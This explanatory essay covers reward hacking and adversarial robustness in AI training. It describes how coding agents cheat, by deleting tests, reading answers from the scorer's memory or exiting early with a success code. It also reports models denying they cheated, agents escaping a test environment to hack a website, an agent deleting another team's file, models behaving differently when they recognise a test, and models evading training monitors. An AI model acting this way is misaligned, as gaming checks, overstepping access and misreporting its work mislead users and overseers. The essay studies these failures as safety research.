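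The incentive is high in the first two rows because the helper's score is the training objective, so training reinforces whatever fools the helper. Imitation rewards only a close match to the examples, but it can't take a model much beyond human ability. Amplified imitation tries to overcome this limit by having a model that imitates people send simpler questions to copies of itself. The model could easily trigger its own weaknesses, but its training doesn't reward doing so, though one bad answer could cause errors in the answers built on it. Testing tools don't directly provide a training signal, but each time a developer fails a model, adjusts its training and tests it again, the model gets another chance to pass by exploiting a flaw in the test.

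Gleave and McLean worried more about vulnerable helper models than about a vulnerable main model, because a fooled helper can leave the main model with the wrong goals. They gave a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it only afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that they would never solve it. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

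They also gave a counterexample to their own worry. A reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for arriving, 3 points for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs, and −10 points for a crash. A car trained on it has a silly flaw that an attacker could use to waste the passenger's time, but it still avoids crashing. The example relies on Christiano's wide margin, so it holds only if the reward model's errors don't affect the outcomes that matter.

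Gleave and McLean thought robust helpers were unlikely to arrive soon, so they favoured methods that tolerate some failures. Developers can keep testing tools out of training, use several unrelated kinds of test, and periodically reset the main model to an earlier state and retrain it with the current overseer. The overseer then only has to avoid being exploited repeatedly in the same way. They also liked best-of-$n$ because it performs comparably to reinforcement learning while staying closer to the starting model. That advantage is doubtful because it relies on comparing the two methods by KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues had advised against.

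### Reward hacking in models of 2025 and 2026

Coding models get much of their reward from test programs, not from a learned judge. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the agent receives an old copy of a public software project and a description of a bug, and earns its reward if hidden tests then pass. Known ways to cheat include deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a success code. An agent may also find the real fix in the project's later history, which often comes with the copy. People wrote these tests, so cheating on them is specification gaming rather than exploiting a network's misjudgement, but training optimizes against the measure in the same way.

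*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, gives clear examples from OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer in the scorer's memory, returned it, and disabled the step needed to time the work. o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of research tasks, where o3 could read the whole scoring program, and it occurred in every run of one of those tasks.

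o3 could often identify cheating as contrary to what the user wanted. When METR asked whether one plan to cheat followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. The model still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the task was presented as help for scientists whose research had real consequences.

This is closer to a malign failure, in Christiano's sense, than anything in the image experiments, because o3 competently did something it could identify as unwanted. However, on some other tasks o3 consistently judged that its cheating did fit the user's intentions, and it may have treated some tests as a game. METR considered the behaviour fairly harmless so far because o3 described its tricks openly.

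It also isn't clear whether such a model aims at high scores or has picked up habits that used to earn them. Turner's argument relies on this distinction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) approaches this by testing whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader. It cites earlier work in which o3's reasoning about graders increased over a long run of reinforcement learning.

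The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that most of the models would not admit it when asked, so other models cannot be relied on to be as open as o3. AISI pointed out that cheating can mislead users wherever success is hard to check.

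The consequences can also reach beyond a test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. It also mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. The study matters for the misalignment reading because it suggests that exploiting a flawed measure can change what a model does elsewhere.

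By December 2026 some models cheated much less than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of its results, including four that InternetUA reported:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
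| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test covers more than tampering with a score. In one scenario described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In a quick experiment that peralice (2026) called very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, adding one line saying that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. On peralice's wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent, although Gray Swan found no difference between them. The rates evidently depend a good deal on the tasks.

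### Punishing the cheat or fixing the test

METR warned that the obvious remedy, penalising cheating that a second model detects during training, also rewards cheating that this monitor misses. The monitor then becomes another model that the main model is rewarded for fooling. METR cited research in which strong training pressure taught models to evade the monitor.

Other methods avoid this because they don't rely on detection. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks in which it could earn full reward by writing its own test that always passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote such a test alongside a wrong solution in up to 49.8 percent of responses when the prompt matched the training prompt. Adding a training constraint called PPR suppressed the cheating under every prompt tested and kept the gains in accuracy. PPR didn't require changing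 the reward or identifying the exploit.

METR preferred to use the monitor to find exploits and then repair the scoring program, so that cheating no longer raises the score, whether or not anyone notices it. Developers can't repair a learned reward model line by line, as they can a test program. The nearest equivalent is to collect new human judgements on the bad answers it scored highly, which works only while people can still tell that those answers are bad.
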